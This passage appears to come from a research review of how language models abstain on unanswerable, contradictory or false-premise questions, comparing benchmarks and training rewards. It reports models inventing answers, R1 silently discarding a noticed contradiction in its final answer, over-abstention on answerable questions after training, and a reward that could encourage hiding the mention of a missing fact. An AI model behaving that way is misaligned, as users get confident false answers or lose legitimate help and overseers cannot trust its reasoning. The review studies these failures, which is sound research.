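| Premise removed from a competition problem | 3.8 | 30.8 | 15.4 |

All three models usually abstained when the question was unrelated to the story, such as a question about pencils after a story about cookies, but they rarely abstained on competition problems. The competition results are imprecise. The percentages match 2, 16 and 8 problems out of 52, although the set is supposed to contain 58.

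R1 did badly on the formulas, which should be among the easiest questions to reject. When asked for the value of *a*, with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Non-reasoning models can have this weakness too. Gemini 1.5 abstained on only 20% of the formulas, and GPT-4o abstained on fewer than o1, a reasoning model.

The same data show which kinds of abstention reasoning training removed. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and its distilled version, s1.1.

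| Defect | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 | Share of abstentions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched story | 98.3% | 57.0% | 42% |
| Undefined formula | 44.0% | 18.0% | 59% |
| Number removed | 44.0% | 16.0% | 64% |
| Competition premise removed | 15.4% | 15.4% | None |

Recall fell by the most percentage points on mismatched stories, where the original model's recall was almost perfect. Reasoning training can therefore make it hard for a model to catch even a defect that it almost always caught before. s1.1 lost a larger share of its abstentions on formulas and altered GSM8K problems. On competition problems, the original model rarely abstained in the first place.

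Newer models also give definite answers when they lack the information for one. *CausalDS* (2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, on questions about cause and effect. Sometimes the data can't settle the question, for example because an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Treating such questions as answerable accounted for 59% of reasoning errors, and abstaining needlessly accounted for 19%. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often any model abstained. GPT-6 Astra was the least likely to treat an unanswerable question as answerable.

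### When the conditions contradict each other

A contradictory problem contains too much information instead of too little. A model might detect a contradiction more easily than missing information, because both conflicting statements are in the problem. But it can also ignore one of them and calculate an answer from the other.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested whether models point out such errors. (This is a different team from the one that trained Qwen3 and Llama models and measured abstention before and after.) Their benchmark, PCBench, has 1,200 flawed problems at three levels of difficulty. It includes four kinds of error:

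- a new statement that directly contradicts an existing one
- a false conclusion that conflicts with several statements taken together
- a mistake in a partial solution that the model must continue
- a mistake in a worked solution, followed by a question about something else

Only the first two make the problem itself contradictory. In the others, the original problem is sound, and the model should correct the solution rather than abstain. A model also gets credit if it points out the error and then answers, so these scores are not abstention rates.

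Models did best on direct contradictions, where DeepSeek-V3 pointed out more than 55%. They did worse when they had to infer the conflict, and worst when continuing a faulty solution. Across all four kinds of error, the share DeepSeek-V3 pointed out fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

Reasoning did not have a consistent effect. The table shows how often models pointed out an error without being asked to check for one.

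| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.7% | 35.3% |

R1 pointed out errors only half as often as DeepSeek-V3, but the three Qwen3 models did better with reasoning on than off. The Qwen3 comparisons are between two modes of the same model, so they show that writing out a trace can help, but they don't show that reasoning training did. Li, Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on the two harder kinds of error. Working through a solution may expose a mistake that a quick reading would miss.

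R1 can work around a contradiction without reporting it, as its response to one problem shows. The problem gives the amount of yarn Mariah used as a quarter of a 364-yard skein, which is 91 yards, but also as 182 yards. R1's trace identifies the conflict, raises the possibility of a misprint and then discards the fraction. Its final answer gave the total as 364 yards and didn't mention the contradiction.

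*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on contradictions hidden in much harder problems. The researchers had a DeepSeek model solve problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and plan a contradiction that would break each solution. A model then rewrote each problem to include the contradiction. After the researchers checked the final test set by hand, it had 47 contradictory problems based on the 2024 and 2025 contests.

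The UnsolvableQA dataset also includes puzzles that a program can prove impossible. In one type of maze, for instance, the program blocks a junction that every route must pass through. The table shows the percentage of impossible problems that each model identified.

| Problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine given numbers to make 24 | 77.5 | 50.0 | 94.0 |
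| Visit every point in a network once and return | 94.0 | 82.0 | 98.0 |
| Hitori, a number-grid puzzle | 86.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard maze | 98.0 | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| AIME problem with a contradiction | 40.3 | 42.5 | 21.2 |

Gemini 3 identified at least 90% of the impossible puzzles of each type. It identified only about a fifth of the contradictory AIME problems, even though it solved 95% of the unaltered ones.

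One possible reason is that solving a maze requires a model to check whether a route exists, and a route through a wall is plainly wrong. An AIME problem instead asks for a number, which a model may be able to get without using every condition. These models may also have seen the original 2024 and 2025 problems in training and answered those instead.

High detection rates can also be misleading. Before any training on the dataset, Qwen3-1.7B identified 85.6% of impossible easy mazes but solved none of the possible ones, so it may have called most mazes impossible regardless of whether they were. That can't explain Gemini 3's results, because Gemini 3 solved at least 94% of the possible puzzles of every type.

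These results don't settle whether models notice contradictions more often than omissions, because the problems and scoring differ too much. SUM would allow a fairer test because it includes problems with deleted conditions and problems with impossible ones, but Liu and colleagues report results for SUM as a whole, not for each type of alteration.

### False premises

A question with a false premise is complete but assumes something untrue. A model may need knowledge of the world to notice this, whereas it can find a contradiction in a maths problem by checking the text.

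*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested widely used models on questions about health, science and general knowledge. The reasoning models were 2 to 11% more accurate than the others, but still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false assumptions. Their answers also depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption. The reasoning models' small advantage may not contradict the losses on AbstentionBench, because the paper compared different models, which may differ in more than their reasoning training. Reasoning might also help a model recall the fact that disproves an assumption.

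Failures on false premises vary widely even among small models. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model built to run on a user's device invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, versus about 26% and 13% for comparable Gemma and Llama models. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions. Comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but it shows how much other differences between models can matter.

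Madiraju offers the closest comparison between an omission and an unsupported premise. In the first version, the question asks for a fact that the text doesn't contain. In the second, the question states that fact as given and asks for something that depends on it. On GSM8K problems, three small models flagged the second version as unanswerable 11 to 38 percentage points less often than the first.

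On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the result depended on the model. The smallest Gemma model flagged 94.7% of the omissions but 52.7% of the stated premises, which were invented, though nothing in the text proved them false. Two Qwen2.5 models flagged at least 94% of both.

### Visibility, plausible values and practice

The most obvious explanation for these patterns is that models abstain when a defect is easy to see. This fits the results for GPT-4o and o1, which caught mismatched stories far more often than missing premises in competition problems. It also fits PCBench, where direct contradictions were easier to catch than inferred ones. All five reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested also abstained more often on UMWP's simple word problems than on SUM's competition problems.

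Visibility probably limits how many defects a model can catch, but it doesn't explain why a model answers a question after noticing a defect in it. Fan and colleagues found that R1 expressed suspicion about every formula but abstained on only 6% of them. In PCBench, o4-mini pointed out 4.0% of errors unprompted and 74.2% when told to check the premises. It could find most of the errors, but without that instruction it either didn't look for them or didn't report them.

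Another possibility is that models answer when they can easily supply a plausible value. A discount of 25% is an ordinary assumption, and a multiple-choice question lists possible answers, but a story about cookies suggests no particular number of pencils. This could explain why R1 rejected most of the mismatched stories but few of the problems with a number removed.

Madiraju tested this idea more directly by varying whether an invented premise was usable. As described above, models were less likely to object to usable premises, whether the premise was about someone in the story or a stranger. In a further experiment, he altered a value in a worked solution and had the smallest Gemma model continue. Deleting a value near the end made the model work it out again, and it recovered the correct answer 97.9% of the time. When he replaced the value with a wrong one, the model usually didn't rework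 it, and the recovery rate fell to 34.5%.

This is the best experimental support for any of the three explanations, but it comes from small models, and Madiraju did not compare them before and after reasoning training. The explanation also does not fit one kind of question. Naming a country for the 2050 Olympics is as easy as inventing a discount, yet models almost always abstain on questions like this in Known Unknowns.

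Training data could explain that exception, since developers may include many examples of how to respond to questions about the future. The Tülu 3 models provide some evidence that such examples matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instruction and preference tuning improved abstention in most categories, but recall on questions with underspecified context dropped sharply during instruction tuning. They suggest the training data contained too few questions of this kind.

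Tülu's data included part of CoCoNot, whose categories cover false premises, subjective questions and unknown answers. CoCoNot also has some underspecified questions, but AbstentionBench classifies the dataset they come from as underspecified intent, not underspecified context. CoCoNot therefore seems to have offered little practice with underspecified context, the category that got worse. This is only a correlation, and the training data of most other models, including R1 and o1, are not public.

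## Does adding unanswerable problems to the training data restore abstention?

Song and colleagues repeated their training runs after replacing part of the training set with SUM problems, and abstention on unanswerable math rose far above its starting level. They also changed the reward so that, on altered problems, "I don't know" earned 1 and any definite answer earned 0. On solvable problems, a correct answer still earned 1 and anything else earned 0.

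Under this reward, abstaining is a bet that the problem has no answer. Let u be the probability of that, given whatever the model can detect, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better if and only if

u > p/(1 + p).

The threshold is one half for a problem the model would certainly solve and 1/11, or about 9%, for one it would solve one time in ten. The reward therefore favours abstaining on hard problems even when they are probably answerable.

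If a model can't tell altered problems from sound ones, u is the share of altered problems in the training set. With 10% altered, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering on problems that the model solves less than 11% of the time. With 30% altered, that threshold rises to 43%. With 50%, abstaining earns more on every problem that the model doesn't always solve.

### Five mixtures

Song and colleagues trained each of their four models with 0, 1, 10, 30 and 50% SUM. The table compares 0% with 10%. The first three rows show abstention on unanswerable questions and the rest show accuracy on solvable ones, all in percent.

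| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
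| Minerva (undergraduate math) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

(The paper prints a loss of 1 point for Llama on GSM8K, but its own accuracies give 4.)

In three of these models, adding unanswerable problems did more than restore abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before any reinforcement learning and on 85% after training that included unanswerable problems.

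The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, needed 30% SUM before its average abstention rate on the three unanswerable tests reached about 90%, possibly because it produced too few abstentions to reward. At 10% SUM, about 100 of the 1,024 responses in each training step were to altered problems, so a model that abstains on 1% of those produces about one rewarded abstention per step. The same shortage could explain why 1% SUM, with only about ten responses to altered problems per step, had almost no effect on any model. The two instruction-tuned models learned fastest and often levelled off within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

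When SUM made up 10% of the training data, accuracy fell by up to 5 points on GSM8K and up to 10 on AMC 2023. The AMC test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems, though Song and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each. The model that lost 10 points was also the one that hardly learned to abstain, so needless abstention is an unlikely cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 5-point loss on GSM8K is better evidence of a real drop in accuracy because it amounts to 66 of 1,320 problems. But the accuracy figures don't show whether the model got those problems wrong or declined to answer them.

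The losses were larger at 50% SUM. Average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped from a peak of 49% to 43%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50 and 53% in all five mixtures. Mislabelled problems may account for some of the lost accuracy. If 13% of the altered problems still had an answer, as the reviewers' sample suggests, the 50% mixture rewarded abstention on about 2,600 solvable problems.

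Even so, these models kept solving most of the problems they could solve before. If they had been unable to tell altered math problems from sound ones, they would have done best at 50% SUM by always abstaining, so they must have learned some way to tell them apart.

### SelfAware without its answerable questions

The rise to 94% and 99% on SelfAware looks like the most impressive result, because the models had trained only on math. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than just picking up surface heuristics.

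The SelfAware evaluation left out the dataset's answerable questions, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything except math problems would score 100%. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also abstained more on SelfAware than on SUM, the kind of problem they were trained on. That could be because questions about aliens or the meaning of life are easy to recognise as unanswerable, but abstaining on every non-math question would produce the same pattern. Including the answerable questions would have been an easy way to tell which explanation was right.

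*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores above 79 on SelfAware and SUM for a trained Qwen3-4B, but these scores also cover only the unanswerable questions.

To test SUM as supervised training data, Li and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning traces for SUM problems and kept about 23,000 that ended in abstention. They mixed these with about 57,000 examples of solvable math, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the mixture, and then applied their usual reinforcement learning on math. They compared the resulting models with their models that had earlier been trained to compare reasoning traces.

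On AbstentionBench, the SUM models had higher F1 than their counterparts but declined many questions they should have answered. The 14-billion-parameter SUM model answered 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% for its counterpart. When the prompt mentioned abstention, the figures were 68.1% and 84.0%. The 4-billion-parameter models had similar gaps of 10.8 and 16.0 points.

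Little of this loss was visible in math. The larger SUM model averaged 67.2% on math tests, the same as a model given the standard training without SUM, and the smaller one averaged 52.9%, compared with 54.2% without SUM. Song and colleagues checked for losses from SUM only on math and one test that also includes physics, so they could have missed a similar loss elsewhere. The evidence about their runs is still indirect, because Li and colleagues used copied traces and a mixture in which nearly 30% of the examples were unanswerable.

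In another experiment, Li and colleagues used rewards to further train models that had finished reasoning reinforcement learning. The 5,000 training items included answerable questions, questions with missing information and questions with false premises. The table shows AbstentionBench results, in percent, before and after this extra training. The rates of needless abstention are calculated from the published precision and overall abstention rates.

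| Model | Recall, ordinary prompt | Needless abstention, ordinary prompt | Recall, abstention prompt | Needless abstention, abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 45.2 → 47.2 | 3 → 4 | 49.9 → 54.5 | 4 → 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.3 → 50.5 | 5 → 6 | 61.3 → 67.2 | 8 → 12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.2 → 48.2 | 4 → 5 | 63.4 → 72.0 | 10 → 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 → 41.8 | 4 → 7 | 42.0 → 58.1 | 8 → 15 |

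Recall rose in every case, but only by 2 to 16 points, far less than the gains of 70 points or more that Song and colleagues report. With the abstention prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 9% more of the unanswerable questions and 8% more of the answerable ones, so almost all of the change was extra caution rather than better recognition of unanswerable questions. The 14-billion-parameter model did better. Its recall rose by nearly 5 points, while its abstention on answerable questions rose by about 1 point.

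### Supervised and reinforcement training on questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested transfer in a way that can distinguish recognizing unanswerable questions from being more cautious in general. They trained models on TimeQA, which contains questions about who held a post or was married to whom at a given time, each with a long document. One question is who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. The right response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom the dataset lists as her husband from 1968 to 1974.

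One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned by supervised training on the reference answers. Another first learned from reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o1, then trained with GRPO. Correct abstention earned 1 and an answer could earn up to 2, half for an exact match and half for overlapping words. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earned nothing. (Both kinds of response could also earn half a point for correct formatting.)

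On TimeQA's easier questions, the GRPO version correctly identified more unanswerable questions than the supervised version. On the harder questions, it identified fewer and mostly guessed. Only the GRPO version was trained on reasoning traces, so these results can't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised version's rate of exact matches with the reference answers on the easier questions also fell from 8.1% before training to 1.8% after, possibly because of a formatting fault.

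Zhou and colleagues then tested both on other datasets without further training. One was SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions that people wrote about a passage to look like answerable ones. The table gives abstention rates after training on the easier half of TimeQA, calculated from the paper's counts for 3,000 questions.

| Model | Training | Abstained when unanswerable | Abstained when answerable |
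|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Supervised | 69% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Traces, then GRPO | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 69% | 22% |

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had 83% recall, but it also declined most of the questions it could have answered from the passage, so recall needs to be read together with the last column. Supervised training made both models better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. For the larger model, the gap between the columns grew from 11 to 47 points, though the model also began to decline more than a fifth of the answerable questions.

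After GRPO, the smaller model almost never abstained on SQuAD, even though its training included some unanswerable questions. A model rewarded for abstaining on one kind of question can therefore fail to abstain on another, even when both are reading tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to generalise, although their supervised 7-billion-parameter model is a partial exception. They didn't train a model of that size with GRPO.

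Liang and colleagues also compared the two methods and found that supervised training made models more cautious. A version fine-tuned on additional traces had the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions, but it also abstained needlessly more often than any other trained version. Their reinforcement learning version better balanced abstaining on unanswerable questions with answering the rest. Together with the SQuAD results, this suggests that supervised examples make models abstain more often in general, including on answerable questions.

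The share of unanswerable questions in the training data strongly affected abstention on TimeQA. With the original share of 12.4%, the GRPO version abstained on 123 of 322 unanswerable test questions (38%) and 228 of 2,544 answerable ones (9%). When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to half, the model abstained on every test question.

The reward made it easy for the model to fall into always abstaining. Judging by its test scores, the first GRPO model would have earned about 1.04 points per answerable question, leaving formatting aside. On a half-and-half mixture, it would average 0.52 by answering everything and 0.50 by always abstaining. A model early in training would answer less well, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. Song and colleagues' models didn't collapse at 50% SUM, perhaps because they learned to spot altered math problems before they learned to abstain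 on everything. A small model may find it harder to tell which questions about a long document are unanswerable.

### Contradictions and false verdicts

Peng and colleagues trained models on UnsolvableQA, their set of contradictory competition problems and impossible puzzles. They created the contradictions either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step of the solution so that it breaks a mathematical rule. A DeepSeek model then looked for the contradiction. If it found none, they gave it the plan for the alteration and had it check again. They kept only problems confirmed as unsolvable.

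One original problem asks for the largest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever someone changes one of its digits to 1. The answer is 5694. Let Q be the first digit of N, and let R be the number formed by its last three digits. The altered version adds the condition that dividing Q + R by 7 must leave the same remainder as dividing N by 7. But 5694 leaves a remainder of 3, while Q + R = 5 + 694 = 699 leaves 6. A model more or less has to solve the original problem to discover this contradiction.

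Their training method, UnsolvableRL, uses GRPO. A correct answer earns 1, and so does the verdict "unsolvable" on an unsolvable problem. The same verdict on a solvable problem costs half a point, while a wrong answer costs nothing. Models can also reply that a problem is beyond their capabilities, which earns a reward only if few of the other attempts in the group succeeded. (The cutoff for "few" rises during training.)

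The penalty is meant to stop models from calling every hard problem unsolvable. Without it, the threshold is the same as under Song and colleagues' reward. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the penalty raises the threshold from about 9% to 37.5%.

Peng and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. The table shows the percentages of solvable problems solved and unsolvable problems detected, averaged over seven test sets. All the trained models had 120 steps of training, except those in the last row, which had 320.

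| Training | Qwen3 4B: solved | Qwen3 4B: detected | Qwen3 1.7B: solved | Qwen3 1.7B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only | 57.7 | 62.6 | 22.2 | 68.8 |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Both kinds | 60.6 | 84.8 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 | 81.5 | 24.2 | 74.2 |
| Both kinds, with penalty, longer | 69.4 | 87.5 | 25.5 | 76.4 |

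Peng and colleagues call the 4.2% "capability collapse". If every training problem has an answer, "unsolvable" is always wrong and loses half a point, so the model learns never to say it. Liang and colleagues' penalty for saying "I don't know" on answerable questions also discourages abstention. When the training set included unsolvable problems, this penalty made the model somewhat worse at detecting them and slightly better at solving the others.

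The second row is harder to explain. Peng and colleagues say that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them, yet training on solvable problems alone raised detection by 24 points in the larger model and 27 in the smaller one. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled on reasoning traces, training on solvable problems alone cut detection from 34.6% to 4.1%, even without the penalty, while accuracy on solvable problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%. The full method, with longer training, brought that model's detection to 58.9%. The paper doesn't explain why the same kind of training raised detection in two models and lowered it in the third.

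The headline detection rate of 87.5% depends heavily on puzzles, which make up six of the seven test sets and are the same types as the training puzzles. On contradictory AIME problems, of which the training set had only 32, the 4-billion-parameter model's detection rate rose from 14.8% to 40.4%. That is a real gain, but the model still missed most of the contradictory AIME problems in the test set.

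Two new kinds of puzzle gave mixed results. Detection of impossible sliding-tile puzzles rose from zero to 15.8%. Detection of impossible logic-grid puzzles rose from 69% to 87%, but the model solved only 8.8% of the solvable ones. It may have been calling most logic-grid puzzles unsolvable, and Peng and colleagues don't report how often it did this to solvable ones. The smaller model may have done the same with easy mazes, since after training it detected 95% of the impossible ones but still solved none of the possible ones.

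### Missing facts or signs of editing?

A model that separates altered problems from sound ones might be checking whether the stated facts determine an answer, or it might have learned what altered problems look like. The instructions for building SUM ruled out words such as "unknown", but a reward for abstaining on altered problems reinforces the use of any other clue that identifies them, such as a vague quantity, a missing question or a pattern in o3-mini's phrasing that no person would notice.

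Quirks of o3-mini's style can't explain the abstention rates of around 80% on UMWP, because people altered those problems by hand. But Song and colleagues modelled SUM's five kinds of alteration on UMWP's, so a model that learned to abstain whenever a problem contains "some" or "more than 20" would do well on both.

Testing a model on the original and altered versions of the same problem helps rule out the possibility that it has just become more cautious overall. The model should answer the original and abstain on the altered version, and counting the pairs where it does both is more informative than averaging each version separately. If a model abstains on 80% of altered problems and 20% of originals, it could be abstaining on only the altered version in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

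However, pairing each unanswerable problem with its answerable original can't rule out that a model relies on traces of the editing, because those traces also differ between the two versions. For example, a model could spot most of the unanswerable copies in Kirichenko and colleagues' altered GSM8K problems by their length.

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reduced such cues by using formal rules to build matched pairs of impossible and answerable prompts. The impossible prompts include cot(−540°), which is undefined, and a Python expression that treats a number as text. In 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated the two kinds of prompt before the model wrote anything. Using this direction to pick the impossible prompt from one of each kind gave the right answer 94% of the time on average. The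 models still answered some impossible prompts, for example giving 0 for cot(−540°).

When Du and Hu shifted the activations along this direction, models became more or less likely to treat a problem as invalid, depending on the sign of the shift. In the clearest cases, this changed 33 to 52 percentage points more responses than a shift in a random direction. Training on unanswerable problems may therefore work partly by connecting a signal the model already has to a response it seldom gives. That would fit how quickly Song and colleagues' instruction-tuned models learned. But Du and Hu's evidence covers broken formal rules, not missing premises, and they warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category.

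A better control for SUM would add a third version of each problem, edited just as heavily by o3-mini but still answerable. For instance, o3-mini could replace one condition with an equivalent one or delete an irrelevant detail. A model that checks the facts should answer this version, while one that reacts to editing would probably abstain. No such test is reported for any of the training experiments above.

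Naturally flawed problems, such as those in *Soohak*, avoid the issue because nobody edited them to remove an answer. *Soohak* also gives no credit for a bare refusal, so a model would not benefit from having learned to write "I don't know" automatically. Testing a SUM-trained model on these problems would be informative, although research-level mathematics might be too hard for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for the test to be fair.

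Even a model that checks for missing facts could accept an invented premise. In Madiraju's GSM8K tests, models committed to an answer 1.5 to 2.3 times as often when the invented premise was usable as when it was irrelevant. When the premise is usable, the problem has no missing facts for the model to find. SUM has no category for unsupported facts like these, so training on it might not fix this weakness, and none of Song and colleagues' tests was designed to reveal it.

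## Do different rewards, reasoning formats or prompts work better?

Training a model on unanswerable problems makes it abstain more often, but it can also make the model decline questions it could answer. Several teams have tried to avoid this by changing the reward, prescribing the order of the model's reasoning steps, or changing only the prompt, without further training. Some gains are large, though a simple prompt sometimes works as well as training.

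One way to compare the methods is to subtract over-abstention from abstention recall. The difference is about zero for a model that abstains at random, however often it abstains, and 100 points for a perfect model. None of the models that received extra training has more than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

### Judging the question before solving it

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* proposes a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first list what the question provides, check whether anything necessary is missing, and judge the question "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it is unanswerable, the model must stop reasoning at once and tell the user what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats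 two slices, and the problem is to find how many slices are left. The model judges this "unanswerable" because the question doesn't give the number of slices in the whole pizza.

Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 1,091 responses that GPT-5.2 had written in this format. They then used GRPO on a mixture of missing-premise and sound problems, with a reward that adds up four terms:

- Format: 1 if the response follows the required structure.
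- Consistency: 1 if the response matches the verdict. A model that says "answerable" must answer, rightly or wrongly.
- Task: 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, −1 for a needless abstention and 0 otherwise. This term applies only if the response has earned the first two.
- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1, for failures only. Among invented answers to defective problems, shorter responses score higher. Among failed responses to sound problems, longer ones do.

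Let u again be the probability that a problem has no answer, and p the chance that the model solves it if it does. Ignoring the small length term, abstaining earns more on average if and only if u > (1 + p)/(2 + p). This threshold rises from one half, for a problem the model could never solve, to two thirds, for one it would always solve. This reward therefore never favours abstaining on a problem that probably has an answer, unlike the reward that Song and colleagues used.

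For comparison, Gu and colleagues trained the same models on the same problems with the task term alone. They also tried, without any training, a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the information it needed, to say so if it didn't, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained when unanswerable | Answered sound questions | Correct on sound questions |
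|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Plain training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
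| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Plain training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

(The paper's text gives 77.8% as the share of gaps that Qwen noticed after plain training, but its tables give 69.4%, which fits its other figures.)

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. The format makes this likely, because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop there. Nearly all the remaining failures came from undetected gaps. Qwen still missed the gap in 27% of the unanswerable questions.

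The loss of accuracy on sound questions may be larger than the last column suggests. After the fine-tuning stage alone, Qwen answered only 76.8% of the sound questions, yet the paper lists it as correct on 89.0%. So the last column seems to give the share of answered questions that the model got right. If so, the Judge-Then-Solve models solved about 80% and 88% of all the sound questions, 12 and 9 points below their starting levels.

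The verdict's contribution is also unclear. Another version had fine-tuning and the length term but no verdict. It abstained on 61.1% of unanswerable questions with the DeepSeek model and 69.2% with Qwen, and on only 2.3% and 1.6% of the sound ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the DeepSeek model 59 points without the verdict and 81 with it, but Qwen scores about 67 either way. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of this.

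They also checked whether plain training harms harder mathematics. Given eight attempts at each of 450 difficult problems, the trained DeepSeek model solved five more than before training, and the trained Qwen model solved two more. They did not check the Judge-Then-Solve models, which lost more accuracy on the ordinary questions.

### Penalising reasoning after the gap

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* targets the text that a model writes after it has noticed a gap. The proposed reward, SURE, is

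r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. If the judge finds none in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero. These examples show what the formula gives for an unanswerable question.

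| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at sentence 12 and abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap and invents an answer | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and invents an answer | 0.13 |

The reward strongly favours stopping early, but an invented answer scores four times as much if the trace never mentions the gap. A model that can't yet abstain reliably could therefore gain by not mentioning the gap, or by mentioning it later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for delays and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest.

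The experiments compared the SURE reward with two simpler ones, using four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One simpler reward depended only on whether the response was correct. The other also subtracted 0.0001 for every token beyond a limit of 200, or 512 for the largest model.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens when answerable | Tokens when unanswerable |
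|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,055 | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | −0.02 | 1,068 | 1,170 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | −0.09 | 275 | 243 |
| SURE | −0.03 | 689 | 591 |

SURE seems to have raised abstention recall by roughly 15 to 18 points on average. The paper reports the average gain as 14.7% in its abstract and 0.175 in its results. It doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures may cover different models or tests.

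Accuracy-only training, which uses the simplest reward, did about as well as SURE. On a test of grade-school math, it gave better answers in all four models and higher abstention recall in three. On AbstentionBench, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained on 73% of subjective and false-premise questions after accuracy-only training and 61% after SURE. On the other unanswerable questions, they abstained 85% of the time after accuracy-only training and 77% after SURE. SURE preserved more accuracy on the benchmark's answerable questions, but its clearest advantage is that it produces shorter traces.

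The grade-school results also make it harder to judge how much SURE training lowers accuracy on answerable problems. Partway through training, three of the models answered at least 92% of these problems correctly, but by the end they answered only 72 to 76% correctly. Abstention recall had also fallen in Qwen3-4B. These drops are difficult to reconcile with an average loss of 0.03, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

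### Rewarding the right explanation

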